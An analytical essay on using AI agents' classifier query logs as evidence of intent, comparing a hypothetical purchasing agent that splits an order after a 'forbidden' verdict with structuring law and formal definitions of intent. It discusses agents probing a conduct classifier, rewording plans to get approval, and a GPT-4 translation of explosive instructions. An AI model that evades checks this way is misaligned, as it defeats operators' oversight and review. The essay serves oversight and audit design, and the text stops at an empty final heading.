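# Classifier query logs as evidence of an AI agent's intent

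## What is a classifier query log, and why might it show intent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world, such as buying goods, sending messages or running code, with little step-by-step supervision. The operator is the person or company that deploys the agent and is responsible for it. Agents are subject to rules from the operator and the law, but an agent often cannot tell whether a rule allows a planned action. One remedy is a conduct classifier, a model that takes a description of an action and returns a verdict of permitted, forbidden or unclear. A consultation is a question that an agent chooses to ask the classifier before acting. A classifier query log is a stored record of consultations, showing who asked, the question, the time, the verdict and, if known, what the agent did next.

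A classifier query log might show intent because an agent's questions can reveal what it knew and what it was trying to do. An agent that asked whether it may do something and was told no can hardly be considered ignorant of the rule. A series of queries that differ only slightly may also be probing, in which the agent searches for a version of the forbidden action that the classifier will allow.

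Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $10,000 without approval. It queries the classifier about a $14,000 order, and the classifier returns "forbidden." The agent then queries it about two orders of $7,000 each. Reasonable people could disagree about what this two-entry log shows.

The spending limit is realistic. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a supermarket chain's procurement agent that needs human approval for any order above $10,000. In the paper's scenario, the agent intended to submit a $45,000 order, recognised that no revision would make it compliant, and passed the decision to a manager, who approved it. The scenario does not mention splitting the order into smaller ones.

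### Where the questions would go

The classifier could belong to the operator, or a public or shared institution could run it. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) proposes a design for such bodies, called Model Specification Institutions. They would bring together citizen assemblies, expert panels or digital juries, under selection rules set by the community rather than by AI developers. Each institution would maintain a document stating what conduct its community accepts, along with example cases for training. It would also provide or support a real-time API that an agent could use to request a classification while it works. Hard questions could go immediately to a human jury, or to a model that predicts the jury's answer. The institution would regularly check the model's predictions against real jury decisions. A retailers' association might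 run one institution for its members, and a state might run another so that agents can check whether a court order is valid.

The argument for these institutions is that no operator can write instructions for every situation an agent will meet. Economists know the same problem from contracts between people. People fill the gaps in a contract by looking to outside norms and laws, but these also have gaps, because general rules are ambiguous in particular cases. Societies therefore keep courts and similar bodies to settle what counts as acceptable. Hadfield and colleagues argue that agents will need an equivalent that works at their speed. The purchasing rule, for example, leaves open whether the $10,000 limit applies to each order, to each supplier or to everything the agent buys in a day, so an agent has to ask someone in order to obey it.

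Two recent experiments suggest that current models are bad at learning rules by watching others. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer among agents that shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with an invented word. When the newcomer had only a memory of past rounds, it mostly failed to learn the rule, even when it ran on a frontier model. Adding a component dedicated to inferring rules helped, though unevenly, and the models also copied irrelevant quirks of the group. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 200 steps to learn a hidden rule in a simulated setting such as a café or shop. The strongest language model then finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. Models learned little from sanctions on others, though they learned something from sanctions on their own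 conduct.

Both teams chose arbitrary rules so that they would not be in any model's training data. The results therefore apply more to unwritten local conventions, such as how a particular firm counts an order. They are a poor guide to written rules, which an agent can read.

A verdict of "forbidden" is also weaker evidence that the purchasing agent knew the real rule if the agent has grounds to think that the classifier lacks the operator's authority. In *Normative Modules* (2024), an agent learned to disregard an institution's classifications when enough of the agents around it ignored them.

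Model Specification Institutions remain a proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists them among the institutions that agents may need. It adds that existing institutions may adapt too slowly to implement such designs.

Hadfield and colleagues distinguish competence, the ability to anticipate and avoid sanctions, from compliance, which means following the community's classifications even where a breach would probably go unpunished. A competent agent may still deviate in ways that are hard to detect. A compliant agent can use the classifier to stay within the rules, while one that is only competent can use it to find their limits. Their logged queries may reflect this difference.

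### Consultations and gates

Most classifiers that stand between agents and their actions today are gates, which every action of a given kind must pass before it runs, whether or not the agent wants to ask. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied one such system, in which the agent's software sends each tool call to a decision point. The decision point stores its decision (ALLOW, DENY or REQUIRE_APPROVAL) before returning it. A gate's log can show that an agent tried something forbidden and then tried a variant, but the agent did not choose to submit either attempt to the classifier. When consulting a classifier is optional, the choice to ask suggests that the agent had some doubt about the rule or some use for a verdict.

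Agents do consult a checking tool when they are free not to. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) had agents decide whether solar plants on a simulated power grid could export more electricity, and gave them a tool that checked whether the change was safe. In one version, the agents could ignore the tool. In the other, the grid carried out only approvals that the tool had verified. When the tool was optional, Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in 93% of episodes and Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it in all of them. Requiring the tool raised Haiku's rate to 99.7% but did not reduce its violations, which numbered 10 in the optional version and 12 in the required one, out of 164 unsafe cases in each. In all but one of the agents' violations, the tool had wrongly verified the approval.

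That last result shows how a log can clear an agent of bad intent. If the checker wrongly returned yes, the log would show that the agent asked and relied on the answer. The experiment is only partly relevant to intent, since Xia measured how often agents used the tool but did not test why.

Many systems fall between voluntary consultation and a mandatory gate. Bandara and colleagues instruct their agent to review its rules before every action, and the agent does the judging itself, without a separate classifier. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), agents handling refunds were told to fetch the current policy from a particular tool, and they did so in nearly every trial. A query that an agent makes on instruction is evidence of little except that it follows instructions. Retries can also be part of a system's design. A second paper titled *Think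 Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate that lets an agent resubmit a flagged call if it believes the call was correct. After a second flag, the agent receives feedback with instructions to reply to the user instead. Anyone reading such a log for signs of persistence would first need to know that the gate allows this retry.

No deployed system is known to use an agent's voluntary classifier queries as evidence of its intent. A company could be doing this privately, so the lack of published research proves little, but there is no public track record to examine. The closest working systems are gates, in which a classifier screens actions before they run. One example is the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

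### What a log entry needs to contain

A log of only the verdicts would be useless for judging intent. For the purchasing agent, a useful entry would contain roughly the following.

| Field | In the example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Asker | Identifiers for the agent, its operator and the task | Ties the two questions together |
| Originating request | The instruction that led to the purchase | Separates the agent's own plan from what someone told it to do |
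| Times | When the agent asked and when it received the verdict | Gives the order of events and what the agent could have known |
| Full query | Goods, supplier, amounts, delivery sites | Shows what changed between questions |
| Rule and version | The $10,000 limit as it stood that day | Shows what the verdict rested on |
| Verdict and reason | Forbidden, because the order exceeds the limit | Shows what the agent learned |
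| Later action | Two orders, one approved order, or none | Shows what the agent did with the answer |

Designers of agent records already ask for most of this. Shaw describes entries with the full input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that matches each request to its record. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds the policy clauses behind each decision, whether the system carried it out, and links to the originating request and to the records of other agents in the chain. The asker field depends on stable identities, which is one argument for agent registration.

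Log entries with too little detail cause problems. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data it returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. An entry that read only "purchase query, forbidden" would have the same defect, because nobody could tell whether the next question concerned the same goods.

The later action is the field most likely to be missing, because it happens after the classifier has finished. Even a gate's log may not show whether the action ran. Shaw ran 155,946 requests through the decision point while crashing, freezing and disconnecting its parts. Every decision that reached a client had a record. But 287 requests had a record and no answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline, so a recorded decision did not prove that the action ran. A consultation's log is even weaker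 evidence that the action ran, since the agent doesn't have to act after a permitted verdict. Because verdicts can arrive late, a reader may also credit the agent with knowledge it did not yet have if the log records when the classifier issued a verdict but not when the agent received it.

Entries can also disappear undetected. Shaw set the database to confirm writes before they were on disk, and crashes then destroyed seven decisions over five runs, yet the check for tampering passed every time. Losing the $14,000 query would leave only an innocent-looking question about two small orders. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sensibly recommends that when a required record is missing and nothing else shows a violation, the auditor call the claim undecidable and name the missing record.

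### Two readings of the same log

The queries may have an innocent explanation. The purchasing agent learned from the first verdict that a single order of $14,000 is too large, but not how the limit applies to separate orders. The goods may be for two warehouses that usually buy on their own accounts. The agent also asked before acting and put both orders into one question, which would be an odd way to hide a split. It may simply have been following its design. In the loop that Bandara and colleagues built, an agent whose plan breaks a rule must revise the plan and check again if a revision could satisfy the rule, so an agent working correctly would also submit a variant after a refusal.

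The second plan can also be read as evasion. The agent knew from the same verdict that a purchase of this size needs approval. Instead of asking how to obtain approval, the obvious next step, it kept the total and changed only the quantity the rule is based on. If the classifier judges each order separately and returns permitted, the agent has found a version that passes, and its operator can cite that verdict if anyone complains.

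The two queries alone don't show which reading is right, but the log's other fields help. The honest reading is more likely if the original request named different delivery sites, or if a later entry shows the agent sending the full $14,000 purchase to a manager. It is much less likely if the classifier also forbade the two orders and the agent placed them anyway. A third query, about three orders of roughly $4,700 each, would look a lot like probing. The hardest case to judge is probably also the most common, in which the classifier allows the two orders, the agent places them, and the log ends.

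A crude detector that flags every near-variant after a refusal would flag the honest agent as well as the evasive one. Its false alarm rate, the share of honest cases it wrongly flags, could be high wherever designers tell agents to revise and ask again.

### What recording might cost

The first drawback to weigh in reading logs for intent is that it may deter agents from asking questions. If the question about two $7,000 orders can later count against the operator, a cautious operator may set its agent to ask less. The agent then guesses how the limit works, which the classifier was meant to prevent.

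Logging queries also raises a privacy concern for operators. A purchasing agent's queries reveal suppliers, prices and plans, including plans the operator dropped. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) asks for records that are "tamper-evident enough for audit and minimal enough for privacy". These aims conflict here because an auditor needs the full text of both the original and the reworded query to tell whether the agent reworded it honestly or to evade the classifier.

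The last drawback is the loss of confidential advice. Hadfield and colleagues observe that people learn how their conduct will be judged partly by consulting lawyers and coworkers, and want agents to have digital counterparts to these advisers. A manager who asks a lawyer whether two orders of $7,000 would break a rule can usually rely on privilege, the legal rule that keeps certain confidential communications from being used as evidence. An operator whose agent asks the same question of a classifier that logs its queries may have no such protection.

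## How do courts infer a guilty mind from what people asked beforehand?

Courts cannot observe what a defendant was thinking, so they rely on circumstantial evidence, which lets a jury infer a fact that nobody witnessed. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a case about a gambler who split up his cash payments, the U.S. Supreme Court majority accepted that a jury may infer what a defendant knew from what the defendant did. It cited an earlier ruling about the duty to declare large sums of cash at the border. Officials had posted notices about the duty, which supported the inference that a traveller who ignored it did so willfully. A logged verdict of "forbidden" is a similar notice, and may be better evidence, since a traveller can walk past a sign without reading it.

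Knowing that an act is forbidden is different from intending to do it. A shopkeeper who sells fireworks to a child may intend the sale without knowing that a law bans it. Ignorance of the law is generally no defence, so for most offences a court asks only whether the defendant meant to do the act, which here is the sale. Knowing the law also doesn't show an intent to break it, since most people who look up a speed limit want to obey it.

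A query log shows most clearly that the asker knew the rule. Prosecutors usually don't have to prove this, which limits what the log can add to their case. That knowledge matters most for offences that require a "willful" breach. For other offences, it mainly helps to show purpose.

### Consciousness of guilt

The best-known way of inferring a guilty mind from behaviour is the doctrine of consciousness of guilt. Someone who flees after a crime, destroys evidence, threatens a witness or gives a false explanation may do so because they feel guilty, and that feeling may be a sign of actual guilt. Under the Massachusetts courts' model jury instruction *Consciousness of Guilt* (2024), judges warn jurors that innocent people might do such things for many reasons, and that people who feel guilty are sometimes innocent. Jurors cannot convict on this evidence alone, and the defendant has the right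 to explain the conduct.

Judges have long doubted how much running or lying proves about a defendant's guilt. The New York State courts' *4.24. Consciousness of Guilt*, a guide to the state's evidence rules, collects rulings that describe such evidence as weak and sometimes of only "slight value". New York's highest court reasoned that innocent people may also run or lie because they fear a wrongful conviction. It has also held that neither smiling nor asking for a lawyer is evidence of a guilty conscience.

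Another objection to flight instructions is that jurors may attach great weight to a judge's remarks about what they may infer. According to the *Criminal Jury Instructions for the District of Columbia*, this is partly why the local appeals court wants trial judges to give such instructions only sparingly. In New Mexico, the use note to NMOneSource's *14-5030. Flight* directs judges to give no instruction on the subject at all.

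These objections mostly concern how much weight the evidence deserves, and courts still admit it. But the doubters have a strong point, because flight shows that a person feared something but often doesn't show what. New York admits evidence of flight even when a second crime could also explain why the defendant fled.

The doctrine mainly covers conduct after a crime. A question asked beforehand can be stronger evidence because it may reveal a plan without any inference about the person's feelings. But in the best-known search and chatbot cases, the person typed many of the key questions afterwards, or the two sides disputed what had already happened when the questions were typed.

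### Search histories and chatbot logs

Ana Walshe of Massachusetts disappeared on New Year's Day 2023. Prosecutors dated several of her husband Brian's searches to that day, including "best way to dispose of a body" and a question about how long someone must be missing before others can inherit (Fox News, *Brian Walshe convicted of murdering wife after New Year's Day disappearance*). Newsday (2025) lists another search about whether a hacksaw is the best tool for dismembering.

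Walshe had pleaded guilty to lying to police and disposing of his wife's body, but he denied killing her. His lawyer called her death sudden and unexplained. WBUR (2025) reported that the lawyer asked jurors not to decide the murder charge on what Walshe did to her remains, and that prosecutors cited his searches and purchases as evidence of premeditation. The jury convicted him of first-degree murder in December 2025.

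If Walshe searched for disposal methods after the death, the searches fit both accounts, since a murderer and a man who panicked on finding a body might type the same words. The same search a day earlier would have severely damaged the defence. The inheritance question is stronger evidence because it suggests a motive. The law professor Daniel Medwed told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that prosecutors had used circumstantial evidence to lead the jury to a finding of premeditation. The searches were only part of that evidence.

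In the Palisades Fire case, the dispute was over why the suspect, Jonathan Rinderknecht, asked ChatGPT a question. Early on 1 January 2025 a fire broke out on a Los Angeles hillside where Rinderknecht had been. Firefighters thought they had put it out, but it smouldered underground and resurfaced on 7 January as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people. According to ATF's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), sworn by an investigator at the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, a camera first recorded the 1 January fire at 12:12 a.m., and at about 12:17, while on the phone to emergency services, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT whether you are at fault if a fire starts "because of your cigarettes".

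The investigator thought Rinderknecht wanted to create evidence of a more innocent cause, although the question reads most obviously as a careless smoker's worry. Rinderknecht had recorded his phone's screen for three minutes, capturing both the emergency calls and the question. The investigators had also ruled out a cigarette because of the weather and how quickly the fire grew. Location data from his phone contradicted his account of where he was when he first saw the flames.

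Other parts of the complaint are weaker. It cites Rinderknecht's request to ChatGPT, almost six months earlier, for a dystopian painting with a burning forest, which shows little more than an interest in a common image. The investigator also found it highly unusual that Rinderknecht said he had offered to help the firefighters. New York's highest court was more cautious in a 1985 arson case. It held that the defendant's false statements about trying to help others were consistent with innocence, because an innocent person might have wanted praise or hoped to keep a job.

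Jonathan Rinderknecht's first jury deadlocked in June 2026, with ten jurors for acquittal (Ding and Weber, 2026, *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty*). A second jury convicted him on both arson counts on 20 November (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire*). Jurors named his testimony as key evidence (Eastman, 2026, *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*), so the verdict alone does not show how much weight they gave his question to ChatGPT about liability for a cigarette fire.

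In a Michigan civil case, a company sued a former tire salesman for allegedly soliciting its customers for a rival. During the lawsuit, he asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could still retrieve an email he had deleted a year earlier, then asked whether that was true "even with a court ordered subpoena". Anyone who had lost an email might ask the first question, but the second is mainly useful to someone wondering what an opponent could obtain. The judge found that the salesman's conduct was "compelling evidence" of intentionally holding back information and ordered him to pay some of the company's legal fees.

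The Michigan case comes from *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), a Washington Post review that found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. That number is probably too low, because the reporters worked from public records and local news stories, and neither police nor the parties to a lawsuit have to present in court everything they collect. For example, a chat that led detectives to better evidence might never appear.

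The chats also served very different purposes in the 12 cases. In one, social media companies used a teenager's conversations to defend themselves against his claim that their apps had harmed him, which has nothing to do with a guilty mind. In another, a Missouri student asked ChatGPT at 3:47 a.m., on the night someone damaged 17 cars, whether "they" could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty.

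Nobody has counted the innocent people who typed equally suspicious things and never came to a court's attention. The review therefore can't show how reliable such logs are as evidence of guilt, only that courts now see them. The defence lawyer Michael Price told the reporters that a full chat exchange leaves no doubt about what a person intended. That seems too strong, because the investigator needed a lot of other evidence to interpret one sentence about cigarettes.

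### Structuring and the Ratzlaf case

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Structuring means splitting a larger sum into smaller transactions to avoid the report, and it can be a crime even if the money was obtained legally. It is the closest legal parallel to probing a classifier, because in both cases someone learns where a limit is and then carries out essentially the same plan in a different form.

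In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. After learning that banks also had to report large cash transactions, Ratzlaf bought checks for less than $10,000 each at different banks. His behavior at some banks looks very much like probing. According to Justice Harry Blackmun's dissent, Ratzlaf and his wife tried to buy two checks, one each, and cancelled when the bank told them it would have to file a report.

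Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' reporting duty and had split the payments to avoid triggering it. The trial judge told the jury that it didn't matter whether he knew that structuring was illegal, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The structuring ban already required that a person intend to evade the report, but the penalty applied only to people who "willfully" broke the law. The majority held that "willfully" must therefore also require knowing that structuring was illegal.

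The government had argued that an ordinary person would not structure payments innocently. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied for the majority that the practice is "not inevitably nefarious". A small business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce her risk of a tax audit. Another depositor might fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars. In 1873 the Court had also seen nothing illegal in paying a $20 debt with two $10 checks to avoid a two-cent stamp duty.

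Blackmun thought these examples missed the point, because anyone who splits up tens of thousands of dollars to keep a bank from reporting the money already knows that the law regulates such transactions and can hardly complain of having had no warning.

After the ruling, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not gathered evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring* explains. Congress then removed the willfulness requirement for structuring, effective 23 September 1994. Since then, prosecutors have needed to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the report.

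Congress in effect sided with Blackmun, but it did not make the pattern of deposits itself a crime. A café that deposits $9,500 twice a week because it earns that much has done nothing wrong, even though its bank records are the same as those of a person who is dodging reports. The business owner who fears an audit could now be guilty, because she means to prevent the report, however understandable her reason.

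The previous section's purchasing agent, which asked about a $14,000 order and then about two orders of $7,000, raises the same issues.

| What someone might have to prove | Evidence against Ratzlaf | Evidence in the purchasing log |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the limit | Casino and bank staff told him | The "forbidden" verdict on the $14,000 order |
| Splitting for the purpose of avoiding it | He admitted it | Only an inference from the order and wording of the queries |
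| Knowledge that splitting is itself forbidden | The trial judge did not require it | None, unless a rule or verdict covers split orders |

This two-entry log would fall well short of the standard in Ratzlaf. Under the standard that Congress adopted, the case would depend on the agent's purpose, which the two queries don't settle. An operator could settle whether the agent knew that splitting orders to get around the limit was prohibited by writing a rule against it and showing the rule to the agent, but the agent's purpose would still be in dispute.

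Probing also differs from structuring because a query is not yet an act. Ratzlaf bought the checks, whereas an agent that asks about two smaller orders, receives another "forbidden" and stops has not split an order. Its queries are closer to the purchases that the Ratzlafs cancelled, which were informative mainly because the Ratzlafs then bought single checks.

### Asking as evidence of good faith

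A question can also count in the asker's favour. Massachusetts judges often admit evidence of "consciousness of innocence", such as cooperation with police or a defendant's own report of a related crime. Lawyers may use this evidence in their arguments, but judges don't instruct the jury about it as they do for consciousness of guilt.

The advice-of-counsel defence applies the same idea to questions. A defendant accused of an offence that requires a specific intent can respond that a lawyer had approved the plan. The Supreme Court accepted in a footnote in Ratzlaf that good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice might negate the intent needed for related cash-reporting offences. The defendant must have asked before acting, told the lawyer everything important and followed the advice. If the defendant hid a problematic part of the plan, the lawyer's advice does not cover the actual plan.

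A query log can help check each of these conditions. Its timestamps show whether the agent asked before acting, and the agent's later actions show whether it followed the verdict. Checking disclosure requires comparing the query with the agent's task. If the purchasing agent had asked about each $7,000 order separately, on different days, the classifier would have approved both without being given the overall plan. Even a single query about both orders would be incomplete if it omitted that the classifier had just refused the same goods as one order.

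Unlike a good lawyer, who asks follow-up questions, a classifier that returns one word may never draw out a missing fact, so an honest asker is more likely to leave something out. The classifier may also be wrong, as the checking tool sometimes was in Xia's experiment, but honest reliance on a mistaken verdict is still good faith. On confidentiality, a federal judge ruled in 2026 that a defendant's chats with Claude about his legal defence were not privileged.

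If careful questions count in people's favour, people will also ask them for show. The investigator accused Rinderknecht of asking his cigarette question for roughly this reason, and an operator could have its agent send a few scrupulous queries to the same end. A consultation is better evidence of good faith when the agent had something to lose by asking, as when it cancelled a profitable order after an unfavourable verdict.

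### What carries over when the asker is software

Proof of knowledge carries over best to AI agents. A log can establish that an agent received a classifier's verdict more reliably than a witness can remember a conversation at a casino. But while Ratzlaf still knew about the $10,000 threshold when he reached the bank, an agent may no longer have the verdict when it acts. Operators restart agents and run several copies at once, so the system that received the verdict may not be the one that acted. An agent may also lose earlier messages from its working memory.

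The doctrine of consciousness of guilt applies least well to AI agents, because it depends on feelings such as fear of punishment, and we have little reason to assume that an agent rewords a query because of similar feelings. The innocent explanations also differ. An agent is unlikely to lie because it panicked during a police interview, but it may resubmit a refused plan because its designers told it to revise and try again. Jurors can judge a human defendant's behaviour against a lifetime of experience with other people, but they have much less experience with agents, and two models given the same task may behave differently.

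Inferring purpose from the timing and wording of questions works in part for AI agents too. The salesman's added words about a subpoena would be just as revealing in an agent's query, unless they came from the user's instruction, in which case they are evidence about the user. An investigator can also rerun the agent from the same starting point with one detail changed, which no court can do with a human defendant. If the purchasing agent proposes two orders of $7,000 even when nobody has refused the $14,000 order, the refusal probably did not cause the split.

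The rule that suspicious conduct is never enough by itself should apply at least as strictly to agents' query logs, and arguably more so. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* explains that in many of the cases it reviewed, the transcripts came from devices that police or an opposing party had searched. Someone usually had another reason to investigate before reading the chats. An operator that scans all its query logs for suspicious patterns would have no such reason at the start, and most of the agents it looked at might be honest.

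It is harder to use an agent's queries as evidence of its operator's guilt. Massachusetts courts generally allow an inference of guilt only from a defendant's own words or acts, with a limited exception for those of partners acting to further a joint crime. An operator does not write each of its agent's queries, so a court would first have to decide whether the queries count as the operator's own.

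## What can intent mean for an AI agent, and whose intent does a log show?

Courts can assume that a human defendant had a mind, but nobody knows whether an AI agent has inner experiences. Several researchers have defined intent in ways that don't depend on the answer. Under their definitions, an agent intended the outcomes that explain why it chose one action over another.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention mathematically for an agent that has beliefs about what its actions will cause, gives each outcome a value and picks the action with the highest expected value. Roughly, the agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome.

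Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refined the test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good as the one the agent took. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would cause both.

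### Applying the test to the purchasing agent

Suppose the classifier refuses the purchasing agent's $14,000 order, and the agent then places the two orders of $7,000. Did the agent intend to avoid a manager's review?

In an invented example, the goods are worth 10 points to the agent, and it loses 1 point for a second invoice. An evasive agent also loses 3 points if its order is reviewed. An honest agent doesn't mind a review but gains 4 points if two warehouses each get their own delivery. A third agent has both motives. Instead of splitting the purchase, each agent could send a single order to the manager.

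| Option | Evasive agent | Honest agent | Both motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders, no review | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| One order, with review | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| One order, guaranteed no review | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One order, with review and guaranteed separate deliveries | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| One order, with both guarantees | 10 | 14 | 14 |

All three agents split the order because each one's value in the first row is higher than in the second. If a single order would also escape review, the evasive agent places a single order instead (10 against 9), so it had split the order to avoid review. The honest agent still splits the order (13 against 10), so avoiding review was a side effect of its choice.

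The agent with both motives switches only when it gets both guarantees, so testing one outcome at a time would wrongly suggest that it intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed this problem in the case of a bomber who wants two people dead and would plant the bomb to kill either one. They solve it by finding the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the reason to act, and counting every outcome in that set as intended. Ward and colleagues use the same solution.

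The answer also depends on which alternatives the agent's action is compared with. If the only alternative is to buy nothing, even the evasive agent intended only to get the goods. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who saves one person instead of two because saving two would ruin a pair of shoes. Compared with doing nothing, the rescuer intended to save a life. Only a comparison with saving both people reveals the intent to spare the shoes, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the alternatives to include what society regards as the moral choice. For the purchasing agent, that choice is to ask the manager. An operator defending its agent would presumably prefer to compare the split purchase with buying nothing.

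These point values can't be read from a log, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the test, in which an investigator guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes course. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally to changes in its environment and switches only for a strict gain. For example, an investigator could rerun the purchasing agent with the limit raised to $20,000. If it now places one order, it probably split the original purchase to avoid review. When a single record is not enough evidence, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes generating and testing similar scenarios until the evidence is sufficient or the investigator reaches a preset limit.

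A rerun can still mislead. In one of Ward and colleagues' demonstrations, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused the same request when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but naming the explosive may have helped the model recognize what the text was, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. GPT-4 is old, but the problem is in the method. Telling a purchasing agent about a new limit could likewise change more than its chance of escaping review.

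### Side effects and conditional plans

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) started from criminal law. In this definition, an agent directly intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. If the aim isn't clear, it is enough that the agent had an alternative it expected to be less likely to produce the result.

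By that last condition, the honest purchasing agent also intended to avoid review, since a single order would have gone to the manager. Ashton defends the condition as a description of what courts do when they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts. It works well for someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head, but it seems too strict for purchasing, where almost every choice makes some unwanted result more likely.

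Ashton also defines oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent thought almost certain, such as the passengers' deaths when someone bombs a plane for the insurance. The honest agent would meet this definition too, so an operator that wants to forbid only deliberate evasion needs a test closer to Ward and colleagues' test. The operator could also avoid having to judge intent by basing its rule on total purchases from one supplier in a day, since an agent can break such a rule whatever its purpose.

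Ashton's definition of ulterior intent best fits a consultation, because a query comes before any act. An agent has ulterior intent if it is committed to acting once some condition holds and would then intend the result. A purchasing agent that will place both orders as soon as the classifier permits them has ulterior intent, but an agent that is only finding out how the limit works does not. Their queries may be identical, but an investigator could try to tell them apart by giving a copy of the agent a "permitted" verdict and seeing whether it buys.

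### The case for objective standards

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes rules that would make an agent's actual purpose irrelevant across much of the law. Ayres and Balkin argue that today's AI agents lack human-like intentions, so laws that require intent could leave nobody liable for the harm agents cause. They want courts either to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or to hold the people who design, maintain and use it to a standard of reasonable care. The reasonable-care standard would apply even where the law requires a human offender to have acted knowingly or on purpose.

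One reason the law sometimes requires proof of a mental state is that stricter standards would scare people away from innocent and valuable conduct, such as criticising a public figure. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. That is a fair point about the program, but its operator may still be deterred from letting it ask questions.

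Under their approach, a court faced with the split order would ask whether the operator had taken reasonable steps to prevent such splits. The query log would matter mainly as evidence of what the operator could have noticed.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reject this view as "metaphysical denial". They point out that courts have long decided cases without access to inner mental states. For example, courts enforce a contract that one party claims to have signed as a joke, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. They would treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, depending on its autonomy, its persistence towards a goal, how far its design invites reliance, its opacity and its setting.

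The two sides are closer than this language suggests. Both place liability on people, and the presumption that Ayres and Balkin propose is also a way of ascribing intent. They differ mainly over whether courts should look for signs of purpose in an agent's behaviour.

To show that such signs exist, Gervais and Nay ran 50 trials in which an agent had to build a working server while the test environment introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent never switched to a different goal and almost never repeated a failed command unchanged. Gervais and Nay note that courts infer purpose from such persistence in people. But persistence through these faults is weak evidence of evasion, because users want an agent to work around a missing file, and a prohibition is a different kind of obstacle. In *The Legal Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2026), Nay describes running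 a company that builds such infrastructure, and so has a commercial stake in the question.

A stronger reply, in my view of the dispute's structure, would start from prediction.

Objective standards suit a court that is compensating someone for harm, but an operator also has to decide whether to keep using the agent. The evasive and honest agents may place identical orders, but if the operator bans split orders, only the evasive one has a reason to look for another way around review. Knowing an agent's intent, in Ward and colleagues' sense, helps the operator predict this, whatever standard the courts adopt.

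### Four claims a log might support

A log might support the claim that someone told the agent the rule, that the agent understood it, that the agent persisted after a refusal, or that it changed its description of a plan without changing the plan. These claims need different evidence.

The log alone can prove that the agent was told, provided it records that the verdict arrived.

Understanding is harder to prove. The question about two $7,000 orders suggests that the agent understood $10,000 was a ceiling, but the agent may have mistakenly believed that the ceiling applies only to single orders. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that the sender's purpose could be detected in the internal states of all six models tested, but that three of them did not act on it by default. An agent that ignores the point of a verdict may therefore still have registered it. Later actions help only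 a little, since an order for $12,000 could reflect confusion or defiance. A better check is to have a copy of the agent apply the rule to new cases.

The log alone shows only that the agent kept asking about the purchase. To tell whether it also kept pursuing the purchase, a reader needs to know what it did next. An agent that asks the manager after three refused queries has been persistent in asking, and this may be exactly what the operator wants.

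Showing that an agent changed only its description of a plan, and not the plan itself, nearly always requires a record of what it did next. The purchasing agent's second query openly described a different plan, so it is not an example. Suppose instead that the agent had asked about "routine restocking", received a "permitted" verdict and placed the original $14,000 order. Only the purchase record would show that the plan had stayed the same, unless both queries happened to cite the same supplier's quote. The model's written reasoning can provide further evidence if the operator keeps it.

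### Who was behind the question?

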